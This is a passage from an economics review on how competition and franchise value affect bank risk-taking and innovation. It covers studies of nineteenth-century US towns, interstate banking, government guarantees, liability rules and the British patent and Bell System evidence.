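2. The next census put some of these towns over the line. A new bank there now needed $100,000, but the banks already open did not have to add any capital.
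3. They followed the existing banks for ten years after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890.
4. On each side of the line they fitted a trend relating the outcome to the town's population, and measured the gap between the two trends at 6,000. That gap is the effect of the rule, provided that a town of 6,100 people is otherwise much like one of 5,900.

Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, grew from 4,473 people in 1870 to 7,094 in 1880, so the minimum capital for a new bank there doubled. The sample had about 1,700 towns, of which 285 crossed the population threshold. More than 95 per cent had only one or two national banks, so a single new bank made a large difference to competition.

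Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main results:

| Over the next ten years | Effect of harder entry | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer | 0.21 |
| Loan growth at existing banks | 12 to 15 points lower | 27% |
| Share of existing banks that failed | 7 to 9 points lower | 4% |
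| Share of existing banks holding $15,000 or more of property from bad loans | 8 points lower | 7% |
| Equity as a share of assets | about 3 points higher | 29% |

Where new banks were harder to open, existing banks lent less and failed less, as the competition-fragility view predicts.

The effect on failures is surprisingly large, and its direction is more certain than its size. A failure rate cannot be negative, so a gap of 7 to 9 points means that at least 7 per cent of banks just below the line failed. Yet the average failure rate was only 4 per cent, even though most of the sample was in towns below the line, with the same easy entry. Towns close to 6,000 people may have attracted more would-be competitors than smaller ones. Chance may also have played a part, because the main estimate uses about 1,100 observations near the line, which would include only about 45 failures at the average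 rate.

Carlson and colleagues found that towns with 5,000 to 7,000 people were similar in number of banks, railway connections and past loan growth on both sides of the population threshold, though the larger towns were in counties with fewer farms. They saw no sign that anyone had inflated census counts past the threshold to keep competitors out. When they repeated the test with false thresholds, the effect on entry disappeared. State-chartered banks, which did not have to meet the federal minimum, did not open in greater numbers to fill the gap.

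Some of the results are fragile. When Calef and colleagues dropped the most extreme 1 per cent of banks at each end, the effect on loan growth shrank to between 7 and 11 points and was mostly no longer statistically significant. The effect on entry also shrank when they controlled for growth in local farming and manufacturing, although doing so left fewer towns in the comparison. The failure result depends less on how extreme values are handled, because failure is a yes-or-no outcome.

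### Banks without a safety net

National banks in this period had neither deposit insurance nor a central bank that could lend to them in a crisis. Their depositors could lose money and so had a reason to avoid reckless banks. Their shareholders also had double liability, so a failure could cost them more than their shares. These risks should have discouraged gambling, yet banks still failed more often where entry was easier. The effect of competition therefore does not depend on government guarantees, though guarantees may make it stronger, as the comparison of 79 countries by Beck and his co-authors suggests.

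The lack of a safety net also makes the failures harder to interpret. The data cover the panics of 1873 and 1893, when depositors across the country rushed to withdraw their money. A bank with thin margins and many deposits could fail in a panic even if its owners had chosen their loans as carefully as anyone else.

### Interstate banking

In the 1980s American states began to admit banks from other states, each on its own timetable and often through agreements with particular states. California admitted banks from six states in 1987, including Arizona and Texas, then from Idaho in 1988 and from Nevada and New Mexico in 1989. The federal Riegle-Neal Act removed the remaining barriers in 1995.

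In studies of these changes, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023, *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*) found that competition made banks considerably riskier, while Goetz (2018, *Competition and bank stability*) found that it made them safer.

The working paper by Jiang and colleagues (2017) covers 446 listed holding companies from 1987 to 1995. They assumed that an outside bank is more likely to enter a nearby market than a distant one, so when California opened to Arizona banks, banks in southern California faced a bigger threat than those in the north. They scored each bank a company owned by the states whose banks could now enter its market, giving nearer states more weight, and averaged the scores across the company's banks. With these scores they could compare companies in the same state and year, so a recession that hit all of California could not explain the result. They found that the riskiness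 of a state's banks did not predict when the state opened its market.

The main measure of risk was how much a company's share price moved from day to day. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure raised this volatility by 48 per cent, and reduced franchise value by 44 per cent and annual profit by 0.5 per cent of assets. The results were similar for small companies and for companies that made no acquisitions, so expansion into other states is unlikely to explain them.

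The 48 per cent figure probably exaggerates the differences that the study observed, because it is for a difference in exposure of 0.82 on Jiang and colleagues' scale, taken across all states and years. If a state opens to one neighbour, two local companies 100 and 500 miles from that neighbour's capital differ in exposure by about 0.3. For these two companies, the same estimate implies a difference in volatility of about 18 per cent.

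Share-price volatility is an awkward measure here, as it was in the work of Demsetz and colleagues, because shares become more volatile when the franchise shrinks, even if the bank does nothing differently. Jiang and colleagues describe their measure of franchise value as the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value. But that ratio normally counts debts at book value, and a bank's debts are usually more than 90 per cent of its assets, so the ratio could hardly fall by 44 per cent. A fall that large makes more sense for the value of the shares alone. If shares worth $8 fall by 44 per cent to about $4.50, a $1 change in the value of the bank's loans moves them by 22 per cent instead of 12.5. That is more than enough to explain the whole increase in volatility.

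Jiang and colleagues also estimated the volatility of the companies' assets with an option-pricing model, which is meant to allow for debt, and found that it rose by 85 per cent. This is better evidence that the banks themselves became riskier, but it is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. If the shares lost 44 per cent of their value and their percentage swings grew by 48 per cent, the swings in dollars shrank by about 17 per cent.

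Goetz studied how the same laws gradually lowered barriers to entry in urban banking markets. He looked at failures, bad loans and profits rather than share prices. Banks in markets that had become easier to enter were less likely to fail, had fewer bad loans and earned higher profits. The result held when he allowed for mergers and expansion into new areas.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies may disagree partly because they measure risk differently. Shares can become more volatile while loans improve, and in Arping's model, loans can improve even as banks move closer to failure. But Goetz also found fewer failures, and the studies disagree about profits too.

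The studies may have captured different effects of the same laws. When a state opens its market, the threat of a takeover can push every bank in the state to cut costs and lend more carefully. Jiang and colleagues compare companies within a state and year, so they can detect whether more exposed companies did worse than less exposed ones, but not a benefit that all of them share. When they used a simple measure of whether a state had opened its market, which does include shared effects, they found no clear link with risk. They take this as a reason to prefer their own measure, since states differ in many other ways. The result could also mean that the harm from lost rents and the benefit from better management roughly cancelled out.

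Competition can also make a banking system safer by removing its weakest banks. Carlson and Mitchener (2005), in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, found that branching did this among national banks in the 1920s and 1930s by increasing competition. This strengthened the system without necessarily making the branch banks themselves safer. Jiang and colleagues compare each company with itself over time, so their estimates leave out most of this benefit.

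Corbae and Levine (2018) defend the competition-fragility view in *Competition, Stability and Efficiency in Financial Markets*. The evidence from nineteenth-century towns supports this view, but Goetz's results are a good reason to doubt it for interstate banking.

### Is franchise value the reason?

Jiang and Goetz disagree about how entry affected profits, but in both studies risk moved in the opposite direction to profits. The franchise-value hypothesis predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if profits simply gave banks a cushion against losses, as in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's margin effect, or if good management produced both high profits and sound loans.

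Jiang and colleagues show that franchise value fell and risk rose, but not that one caused the other. More exposed companies were more likely to lend to new customers, whom they knew less well, and this could increase risk even if the bankers were as cautious as before. These companies also earned a larger share of their income from sources other than interest, such as fees and trading. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a move into riskier business, but the share can also rise because interest income falls. If a bank earns $10 in fees and $40 in interest after paying its depositors, fees are 20 per cent of its income. If competition cuts the interest to $30, the share rises to 25 per cent.

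In the nineteenth-century towns, existing banks seem to have reacted to the threat of competition as well as to actual competition. Lending slowed soon after the census figures came out, before many new banks could have opened elsewhere. The effect was at least as large in towns where no new bank opened during the decade. Carlson and colleagues suggest that banks in towns with easy entry lent heavily to keep their customers and deter new banks. If so, some of these banks took more risk because they had a franchise to defend, whereas in Hellmann and colleagues' model banks gamble because they have too little to lose.

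The higher equity ratios at banks in towns with harder entry are weaker support for the hypothesis than they seem. Deposits at these banks grew more slowly, which raised the ratio without any new money from the owners. Equity grew no faster than at other banks, although owners with a valuable franchise might add capital to protect it.

The most direct sign of franchise value is that banks in these towns were less likely to close voluntarily in hard times. Their owners apparently expected future profits worth waiting for, but the lower rate of voluntary closure does not suggest that they chose safer loans to protect those profits.

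## Large banks in 2007–2009 and the losses a firm does not bear

The nineteenth-century banks were small, and nobody expected a government to rescue them. The banks at the centre of the 2007–2009 crisis were very large. Sarin and Summers (2016), in *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, calculate that in 2006 the market value of the six biggest American banks was more than twice their book value, a difference of $492 billion. If that premium was franchise value, their owners had a great deal to lose. Yet Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England counted 101 banks with more than $100 billion of assets in 2006, and about half of them later failed (cited in Bakkar (2018), *Systemic risk, bank charter value, capital structure and international complexity*). Either these franchises were worth less than the share prices suggested, or a valuable franchise did not make the banks careful.

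Among the six American banks, the ratio of market value to book value before the crisis was a poor guide to how far it would fall. Citigroup's ratio fell by 69 per cent from 2.25, while JPMorgan Chase's, the lowest of the six at 1.42, fell by only 31 per cent. But Wells Fargo had the highest ratio, 2.73, and the second-smallest fall. Six banks are too few to test for a relationship.

### Tobin's q before and after the crisis

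Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011), in *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk during the subprime financial crisis*, defend the hypothesis by questioning Tobin's q as a measure of franchise value. Tobin's q rose in the 1990s and afterwards, although deregulation was still exposing banks to more competition. They argue that q can still rank banks by franchise value but is a poor guide to how much of it they have. According to Bakkar's summary, they attribute the rise to more non-interest income, a strong economy and a stock market boom that may have been irrational. They conclude that true franchise value was falling throughout this period, and that the fall contributed to the risk-taking before the crisis.

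This could explain why a general rise in q did not make banks more careful. But if q ranks banks correctly, it does not explain why the highly valued ones took more risk than the others. Bakkar found this pattern in a chapter written with Clovis Rugemintwari and Amine Tarazi, which studied 853 listed banks in 28 countries from 2000 to 2013. One of their risk measures was a bank's average share-price loss on the market's worst 5 per cent of days, which indicates its exposure to a general collapse. From 2000 to 2006, a q one standard deviation higher was associated with 16.7 per cent more exposure. There was no clear link during the crisis, and from 2010 to 2013 the same difference in q was associated with about 3.4 per cent less exposure.

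The pre-crisis link was more than two and a half times as strong at American and European banks with over $20 billion in assets as at those with $1 billion to $20 billion. Banks that grew slowly showed no such link.

Before the crisis, highly valued banks looked riskier, even though a larger franchise cushions a bank's shares and should by itself make the bank look safer. That makes this result harder to dismiss than most results based on share prices. After the crisis, highly valued banks looked slightly safer, but the cushioning alone could explain that, so it is weak evidence that owners had become careful again.

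It is less clear that a high q caused the risk, since a risky expansion can raise both q and risk. To deal with this, Bakkar and his co-authors predicted each bank's q from its value the year before, its market share and its tangible assets, and used the prediction to explain risk. This method works only if the three predictors have no other connection with risk. In the comparison of the three periods, a standard test rejected that assumption for six of the seven risk measures.

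### More capital but less franchise value

After the crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital, and the average capital ratio at the six big American banks rose from 8.4 to 13.3 per cent. Because shares swing less when a bank has more capital, Sarin and Summers expected the annual volatility of the banks' shares to fall from 24.7 per cent before the crisis to about 15.6 per cent, but in 2015 it was 20.7 per cent. Insuring the banks' debts against default cost about three times as much as before the crisis.

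Their main explanation is that the banks had lost franchise value. The premium over book value had shrunk from $492 billion to $13.2 billion by 2015. The market value of the banks' shares had fallen from 14 to 10 per cent of assets, even though regulatory capital had risen. Low interest rates, competition from lenders outside the banking system and new limits on fees and trading had all reduced expected profits. Future profits can absorb losses much as capital does, so a bank can gain one kind of protection while losing the other. When Merrill Lynch sold its stake in Bloomberg in 2008, it raised its measured capital but gave up a stream of profits.

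Sarin and Summers treat franchise value as a cushion against losses, but they do not show that bankers took bigger risks because they had less to lose.

Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested two other explanations for the figures. Markets may have underestimated risk before the crisis, and insuring bank debt may have cost more afterwards because investors no longer counted on a rescue. Sarin and Summers accept part of the first point. The volatility of the six banks' shares averaged 33.7 per cent from 1995 to 2005, and the shares were much less volatile than that in 2015, but the fall was smaller than the extra capital implied. Against the second point, they cite preferred shares, which absorb losses just after ordinary shares and were not fully protected by the rescues of 2008. At the three banks with suitable data, these shares were cheaper in 2015 than before the crisis,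 although lower interest rates should have raised their price.

Sarin and Summers also point out that banks in Canada and Australia, valued at about 2.4 times book before the crisis, came through it well. But investors valued the big British banks at almost 2.2 times book, and the British government had to rescue two of the five in the sample.

Even so, Sarin and Summers do not want governments to protect bank profits for the sake of stability. They would rather make banks raise new capital promptly when markets signal trouble, because official capital ratios can give little warning. Lehman Brothers reported a ratio of 11.6 per cent shortly before its bankruptcy in 2008, well above the average for the six big banks before the crisis. Silicon Valley Bank also met its capital requirements shortly before it failed in 2023, according to *Market-Based Approaches to Bank Capital Regulation and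 Stress Testing*.

### How an expected rescue raises a bank's value

Part of the lost premium may have reflected an expected rescue rather than franchise value, because investors who expect a rescue will pay more for a bank's shares even if it earns no rents.

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $90 of government-guaranteed debt and $10 of its owners' money, and pays no interest on the debt. One year in 20, a crisis cuts the assets by $30. In each of the other years the assets gain $1.58, so on average they gain nothing. But the owners can lose only their $10 in a crisis, and the government pays the remaining $20. The owners therefore gain an average of $1 a year, which is what the guarantee costs the government.

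If investors expect this to continue until the first crisis, those gains add up to $20. The shares are then worth $30, three times book value, and the bank's q is 1.20. This value gives the owners no reason to be careful, though a researcher might mistake it for a large franchise. If the owners switched to assets that could never lose more than $10, the guarantee would be worthless and the shares would fall to $10. The owners would lose $30 in a crisis, but they can avoid that risk only by giving up $20 of the $30.

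In *Government Guarantees and the Valuation of American Banks* (2018), Atkeson, d'Avernas and colleagues estimated how much of the banks' market value came from guarantees. They valued the banks' loans and deposits as if there were no government support, and counted any excess over book value as franchise value. They attributed the rest of the market value to guarantees.

| | 1996–2007 | 2011–2017 |
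|---|---|---|
| Actual market-to-book ratio | 2.12 | 0.98 |
| Ratio in the model | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| Part of the model's ratio due to franchise value | 0.34 | about 0.1 |
| Part due to guarantees | 0.91 | about 0.1 |

On these figures, guarantees account for roughly three-quarters of the fall that Sarin and Summers attribute mainly to lost franchise value. If so, much of that fall was good for taxpayers, who stood to pay less in the next crisis. Atkeson and colleagues credit higher capital requirements and slower growth in bank assets for this. They agree with Sarin and Summers that a crisis as bad as 2008 would still wipe out the banks' shareholders.

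The estimates depend heavily on how risky the banks' assets were. In a simpler version of the model, a bank with no franchise value holds assets about as risky as medium-grade corporate bonds. It trades at twice book value when its debt equals 90 per cent of its assets, but close to book value when its debt equals 85 per cent. The calculation is too sensitive to separate franchise value precisely from the value of guarantees, but it shows that guarantees alone could have produced the high valuations before 2007.

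Government guarantees would also explain much of what Bakkar found. If a high q partly measures the value of a guarantee, banks with a high q should take more risk, especially the largest banks, which governments are most likely to rescue. The link should then weaken once higher capital requirements make the guarantee less valuable.

### Harm to other people

A franchise gives a firm no reason to count the losses its failure would impose on others, even when none of the franchise's value comes from guarantees. Suppose a bank, chemical plant or frontier AI developer has a franchise worth 40, and its failure would do 1,000 of harm to other people. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of failure by one percentage point is worth 0.4 a year to the firm (1 per cent of 40) and 10.4 to society (1 per cent of 1,040).

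If the firm's rents double, its franchise is worth 80. The safeguard is now worth 0.8 to the firm and 10.8 to society. If it costs 0.6 a year, the firm buys it only because of the extra rents. If it costs 5, the firm doesn't buy it with or without the extra rents, although it is worth about twice that to society. The gap between the safeguard's value to the firm and its value to society stays at 10 however large the rents become.

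Raising rents is also an expensive way to get a firm to install a safeguard. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the earlier banking example, a franchise worth 40 represents rents of 2 a year, so doubling it takes another 2 a year from customers or suppliers. That may be worthwhile if it leads the firm to buy the safeguard, because the expected harm to others falls by 10. But a rule requiring the safeguard would reduce the harm by the same amount at a cost of 0.6.

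Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that making a firm pay for the harm it causes may not be a sufficient remedy, because the firm may be unable to pay in full what a court orders. Such a firm or person is called judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a liability of $100,000 than one of $30,000. Shavell also considers an electricity company with $100 million of assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

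In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm of L, the best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)L.

But if the firm has assets of y, which are less than L, and is indifferent to risk as such, it minimises

x + p(x)y.

With y = 100 and L = 1,000, the firm stops spending when 1 more spent on care would cut the chance of an accident by less than a percentage point. Counting the full loss, more care is worthwhile until the reduction is less than a tenth of a point. Care increases with the firm's assets, much as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts, but a firm with very few assets takes no care. A company can deliberately create such a firm by moving a dangerous activity into a subsidiary that owns little.

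### What liability, insurance and regulation can add

Franchise value is still useful despite these limits, because rents help determine how much a firm can pay where it is legally liable for the harm it does. The next table shows what the safeguard is worth to the firm in different circumstances, assuming that a firm whose business survives can borrow against all its future rents to pay damages.

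| | Franchise of 40 | Franchise of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident ends the business, no liability | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Accident ends the business, full liability, no other assets | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Business survives, no liability | 0 | 0 |
| Business survives, full liability, no other assets | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Accident ends the business, full liability, 1,000 of other assets | 10.4 | 10.8 |

Liability adds nothing in the second row, because the accident destroys everything the firm could use to pay. It matters more when the business survives, because without liability the firm would lose nothing. Only a firm with enough other assets to pay the whole 1,000 values the safeguard as highly as society does.

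The form of liability matters too. So far the firm has been liable for any accident it causes, which lawyers call strict liability. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose that a firm with assets of 100 would have to pay out all of them after an accident, but would survive. The yearly chance of an accident is 3 per cent without a safeguard and 2 per cent with it, and the safeguard costs 2. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the firm's expected payments from 3 to 2, which is less than it costs, so the firm does not buy it. Under a negligence rule, it reduces them from 3 to nothing, so the firm buys it. This works only if a court can tell what proper care would have been. The firm also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may enter a dangerous business that it should have avoided.

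Insurance can cover harm that a firm could not afford to pay for, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. The law can require such firms to buy insurance. If the insurer can check whether a firm has installed the safeguard, it can cut the premium for 1,000 of cover by 10 when the firm does so, which gives the firm the right incentive. But if the insurer cannot tell how well a nuclear operator trains its staff, for example, the cover makes the operator less careful.

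Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile businesses. If the chance of an accident is still 1 per cent a year with the safeguard, a fair premium for 1,000 of cover is 10 a year. A firm with rents of 2 would have to raise its prices or close, while one with rents of 12 could afford the premium. High rents can therefore help a firm stay open, although a business that cannot pay for the harm it does may not be worth keeping open.

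A regulator can require the safeguard, whatever the firm owns, provided that it knows which safeguards work and can check for them. A valuable franchise makes the rule easier to enforce. Suppose the regulator has a 10 per cent chance each year of catching a firm without the safeguard, and closes any firm it catches. Going without the safeguard then costs a firm with a franchise worth 40 an average of 4 a year, and a firm with a franchise worth 80 an average of 8. If the safeguard costs 5, the second firm now installs it. The first still does not, because its total benefit is only 4.4, including the 0.4 it gains from fewer accidents. But the regulator must be willing to carry out the threat, which is doubtful if closing the firm would itself cause a crisis.

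## British patents and the effect of competition on innovation

A valuable franchise may affect how hard a firm works on new products as well as how much risk it takes. Economists were debating the effect on new products long before they modelled risk-taking by banks. Much of the debate concerns the profit a firm already earns and whether a rival could take it away.

### Who gains most from a new product

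Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with market power are better placed to innovate than small firms in competitive markets. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, describe two strands of his argument. The first is that a firm will pay for research only if it expects to profit from the result, and it will not profit if competitors copy the result at once. The second is that research takes money, and a firm with thin margins may have none to spare and find it hard to borrow.

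Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, agreed that a large company can bear the risk of research more easily, because it can run many small projects and absorb the failures. But he showed that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than an outsider would, because the innovation partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. This is called the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 from its old product and would earn 16 from a new one that replaced it. The new product would add only 6 to its profits, while an outsider who earns nothing now and would take the whole market would gain 16.

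Arrow's formal model covers inventions that cut costs, where a monopolist has the further disadvantage of selling fewer units. Suppose competitive firms sell 100 units at their cost of $10 each, while a monopolist would sell 50 at $15. An invention cuts the cost of each unit by $1. An outside inventor can charge the competitive firms a royalty of $1 a unit and earn $100. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the monopolist's profit rises by only $52.50.

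Arrow assumed that nobody could challenge the monopolist. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) pointed out that if a rival could develop the new product and enter the market, the incumbent would not keep its old profit of 10 by doing nothing. Suppose each firm would earn 5 after the rival entered. The incumbent would then pay up to 11 to get the new product first, while the rival would pay at most 5.

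| | Profit with the new product | Profit without it | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist with no possible rival | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Outsider who would take the whole market | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Incumbent who expects a rival to enter | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Rival who would share the market | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The incumbent outbids the rival whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined, which is true unless the competitors collude perfectly. But if the new product is so good that its owner takes the whole market, the incumbent loses this advantage, because each firm then earns 16 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

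The threat of entry can even lead an incumbent to do research that it is bad at. Suppose it would have to spend 8 on a product that a rival could develop for 4. With no rival, it would not develop the product, because it would gain only 6. With a rival about to enter, it would spend the 8 to avoid losing 11. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this depends on the rival being unable to sell its patent. If it can, the rival could spend 4, sell the patent to the incumbent for 7 and make 3, compared with 1 from entering. The incumbent would end up with 9, instead of the 8 it would get by developing the product itself. The rival, which is better at the research, would then do it, but the monopoly would survive.

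Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the incumbent could be sure of winning by spending more. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny lead in such a race lets a firm keep its rival out while otherwise behaving as a monopolist. Real research is less predictable. If spending 8 gave the incumbent only an even chance of keeping the rival out, the attempt would be worth 5.5 on average, so the incumbent would not make it.

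Early evidence gave some support to both sides. Griffith and Van Reenen, working with Richard Blundell in the 1990s, found that British industries produced more innovations after they became more open to imports or less concentrated. Within an industry, however, the firms with the largest market shares innovated most. Their share prices also rose more when they innovated, which is consistent with Gilbert and Newbery's argument.

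### An inverted U in British data

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues suggested that competition might increase innovation up to a point and then reduce it. They studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange from 1973 to 1994, grouped into 17 industries. They counted the patents each firm took out in the United States, weighted them by how often later patents cited them, and averaged the counts for each industry and year.

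They measured competition by the Lerner index, estimated from company accounts. They subtracted the cost of capital, set at 8.5 per cent of each firm's capital, from its operating profit and divided the result by sales. A firm with sales of £100 million, an operating profit of £12 million and capital of £80 million would have an index of 5.2 per cent. Deducting the cost of capital makes the index a closer measure of rent than ordinary profit is.

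The fitted curve was an inverted U that peaked at a margin of about 5 per cent, close to that of the median industry. According to the published estimates, an industry with a margin of 10 per cent would produce about 36 per cent fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a margin of zero would produce about 44 per cent fewer. These estimates control for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

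Innovation can also change competition, since a firm with a successful new product may raise its margin or drive out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that affected some industries earlier or more strongly than others:

- The Thatcher government privatised firms in industries such as steel, cars and telecommunications.

- The European single market programme removed trade barriers from 1988, with the largest effects in industries that had been the most protected.

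- The Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the British competition authority, imposed remedies in industries such as brewing and razor blades.

The curve hardly changed when they allowed for this problem, although they used other predictors of competition as well as the policy changes, including imports and productivity in the same industries in France and the United States. The policy changes are not perfect experiments either, because privatisation, for example, gives a firm new owners and often new managers, who may change its research for reasons unrelated to competition.

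### Level rivals and laggards

To explain the curve, Aghion and colleagues modelled industries with two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. A leader earns the same profit however strong competition is, and a laggard earns nothing. Competition determines the profits of firms that are level, because they can collude to keep prices high when competition is weak.

Suppose a leader earns 10 a year and a laggard earns nothing. If competition is weak and level rivals earn 5 each, a firm gains 5 by pulling ahead. If competition is strong and they earn only 1 each, it gains 9. Level rivals therefore innovate more when competition is strong, to escape it. Catching up earns a laggard 5 a year when competition is weak but only 1 when it is strong, although it also gives the laggard a chance to take the lead later. Laggards therefore innovate less when competition is strong,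 which is the effect Schumpeter described.

Competition also changes how many industries have level rivals and how many have a leader and a laggard. When competition is weak, laggards catch up quickly and level rivals are slow to pull ahead, so more industries are level, and stronger competition would make them innovate more. When competition is strong, level rivals soon separate and laggards catch up slowly, so more industries have a laggard, and even stronger competition would discourage those laggards from innovating.

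The next table works through one case of the model, in which a leader's profit is half of its industry's revenue and laggards sometimes catch up by copying, at no cost.

| Competition | Profit of each level rival, as a share of a leader's | Rate at which each level rival innovates | Rate at which laggards catch up | Share of industries that are level | Total rate of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
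| Weakest | 50% | 0.47 | 0.68 | 42% | 0.785 |
| Intermediate | 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 33% | 0.804 |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.74 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.790 |

Total innovation follows a very flat inverted U because the two effects nearly cancel out. Other assumptions about profits and copying can make the curve steeper, but whenever this version of the model produces an inverted U, innovation at either end is less than 10 per cent below the peak. The curve fitted to the British data falls much further at its ends, so the model explains the inverted U better than it explains the size of the drop.

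The shape of the curve also depends on how easy copying is. In the model, competition always increases innovation if copying is easy enough and always reduces it if copying is hard enough. A rising or falling line is therefore consistent with the model, so the model is difficult to test by the shape of the curve alone.

Aghion and colleagues found support for two further predictions of the model. The productivity gap between the best firm and the others was wider in more competitive industries, and the inverted U was steeper where firms were closer in productivity.

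*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* tested the incentives more directly in a laboratory experiment. Stronger competition increased research spending by level rivals and reduced it among laggards, especially when the game was short. This is good evidence that people respond to these incentives as the model assumes, but it cannot show how strong the incentives are in real industries.

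### Is the curve really there?

After two of the paper's authors won the Nobel prize in economics, the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned the inverted U in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025). He thought the plotted data looked like a line that rises and then flattens. Aghion and colleagues had fitted a quadratic curve, which can bend downwards even when the data never do. One of Gelman's readers gave the example of the logarithm of x, which keeps rising as x goes from 1 to 100. A quadratic curve fitted to it peaks when x is about 82 and then falls.

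Aghion and colleagues had also fitted a more flexible curve, which had much the same shape. But at the most competitive end, this curve fell to about 2.5 citation-weighted patents, while the plotted points there were around 8. Gelman suspected that the adjustment for differences between industries explained the gap. If the most competitive industries always patent a lot, the adjustment removes that difference, and only changes within each industry over time affect the shape of the curve.

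Gelman then reanalysed the original data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), using a curve that could rise and then flatten without having to fall. The reanalysis still found an inverted U, with a probability of more than 99 per cent that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. However, this result depended on the strong assumption that the curve has the same shape in all 17 industries, which include ones as different as leather and telecommunications.

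He also doubted that profit margins and patents are good measures of competition and innovation. A firm may have a high margin because it is efficient, and may take out patents mainly to obstruct competitors. Aghion and colleagues also found an inverted U when they used research spending instead of patents, but it was not statistically significant. They had far less data for this test because most British firms did not report research spending before 1990.

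### Evidence from other countries

American data have produced conflicting results. In *Competition and Innovation* (2013), Hashmi studied listed American manufacturers and found that innovation declined mildly as competition increased. He used changes in exchange rates to isolate the effect of competition, because a stronger dollar makes imports cheaper. In a 2011 version with the same title, he used other measures of foreign competition and found that innovation increased with competition. He described both results as robust.

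Hashmi also changed the explanation for the difference between the two countries. In the earlier version, Hashmi assumed that American firms were closer to their rivals in technology than British firms were, and in the published version assumed the reverse. In the earlier version's data, the average technology gap was 0.49 in both countries. The American result is therefore weak evidence for either a positive or a negative effect.

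Profit margins also differed between the two datasets, averaging 24 per cent in American industries and 5 per cent in British ones in the 2011 version. If the British curve applied to the United States, most American industries would be on its rising side, where more competition means more innovation. The 2011 result is consistent with this, but the published one is not.

Griffith and Van Reenen list studies from France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa that support the inverted U, and others from Sweden and Japan that question it. A Spanish study found that innovation simply increased with competition. This may be because weak firms have to innovate to stay in business, which offsets the discouraging effect of competition on laggards in the original model.

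Correa (2012) found a break in the original British data in 1982, when the United States set up a specialist court for patent appeals. Patents increased with competition before that year and had no clear relationship with it afterwards. The British study counted American patents, so a change in American patent law could alter how many patents a firm took out without changing how much it invented.

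Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that on average the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. The positive average seems better supported than the downward half of the curve, because evidence for the downward half depends more on how researchers analyse the data.

### The break-up of the Bell System

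In the early 1970s, AT&T's Bell System had more than 80 per cent of the American markets for local calls, long-distance calls and telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Competitors complained that Bell would not connect their equipment or long-distance services to its local networks, and in 1974 the government sued AT&T. The company agreed to a break-up in January 1982, and its local telephone companies were independent by the start of 1984.

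In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) compared patenting before and after the break-up in two groups of technologies. The first was related to telecommunications, defined as technologies in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974. The second was made up of similar technologies in which Bell had not been active. The two groups followed similar trends until 1982. From then until 1990, American inventors took out 19 per cent more patents a year in telecommunications than the comparison implied (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 31 per cent).

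The increase came from other companies, about 63 per cent of it from firms that already held patents and the rest from firms with none. The research also became more varied, with patents appearing in more branches of each technology. Between 1982 and 1986, the share of Bell's equipment purchases that went to its own manufacturer fell from 92 to 58 per cent, so outside inventors had a much better chance of selling what they developed.

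The same patent court that complicates the British results opened in 1982, a year after software patents became available. Leaving out patents on software and data technology reduced the estimated increase only to 16 per cent. Research spending at other telecommunications companies also rose from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, which suggests they were doing more research, not just patenting more of it.

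Bell's own patents fell by about 24 per cent relative to an estimate of their number without the break-up, based mainly on IBM and Kodak. But the number of its patents in the top tenth by citations rose by about 37 per cent. Watzinger and Schnitzer attribute this rise to a weaker replacement effect. They give the example of an answering machine that a Bell engineer built in 1934, which AT&T kept secret because it feared that people would make fewer calls if their calls could be recorded.

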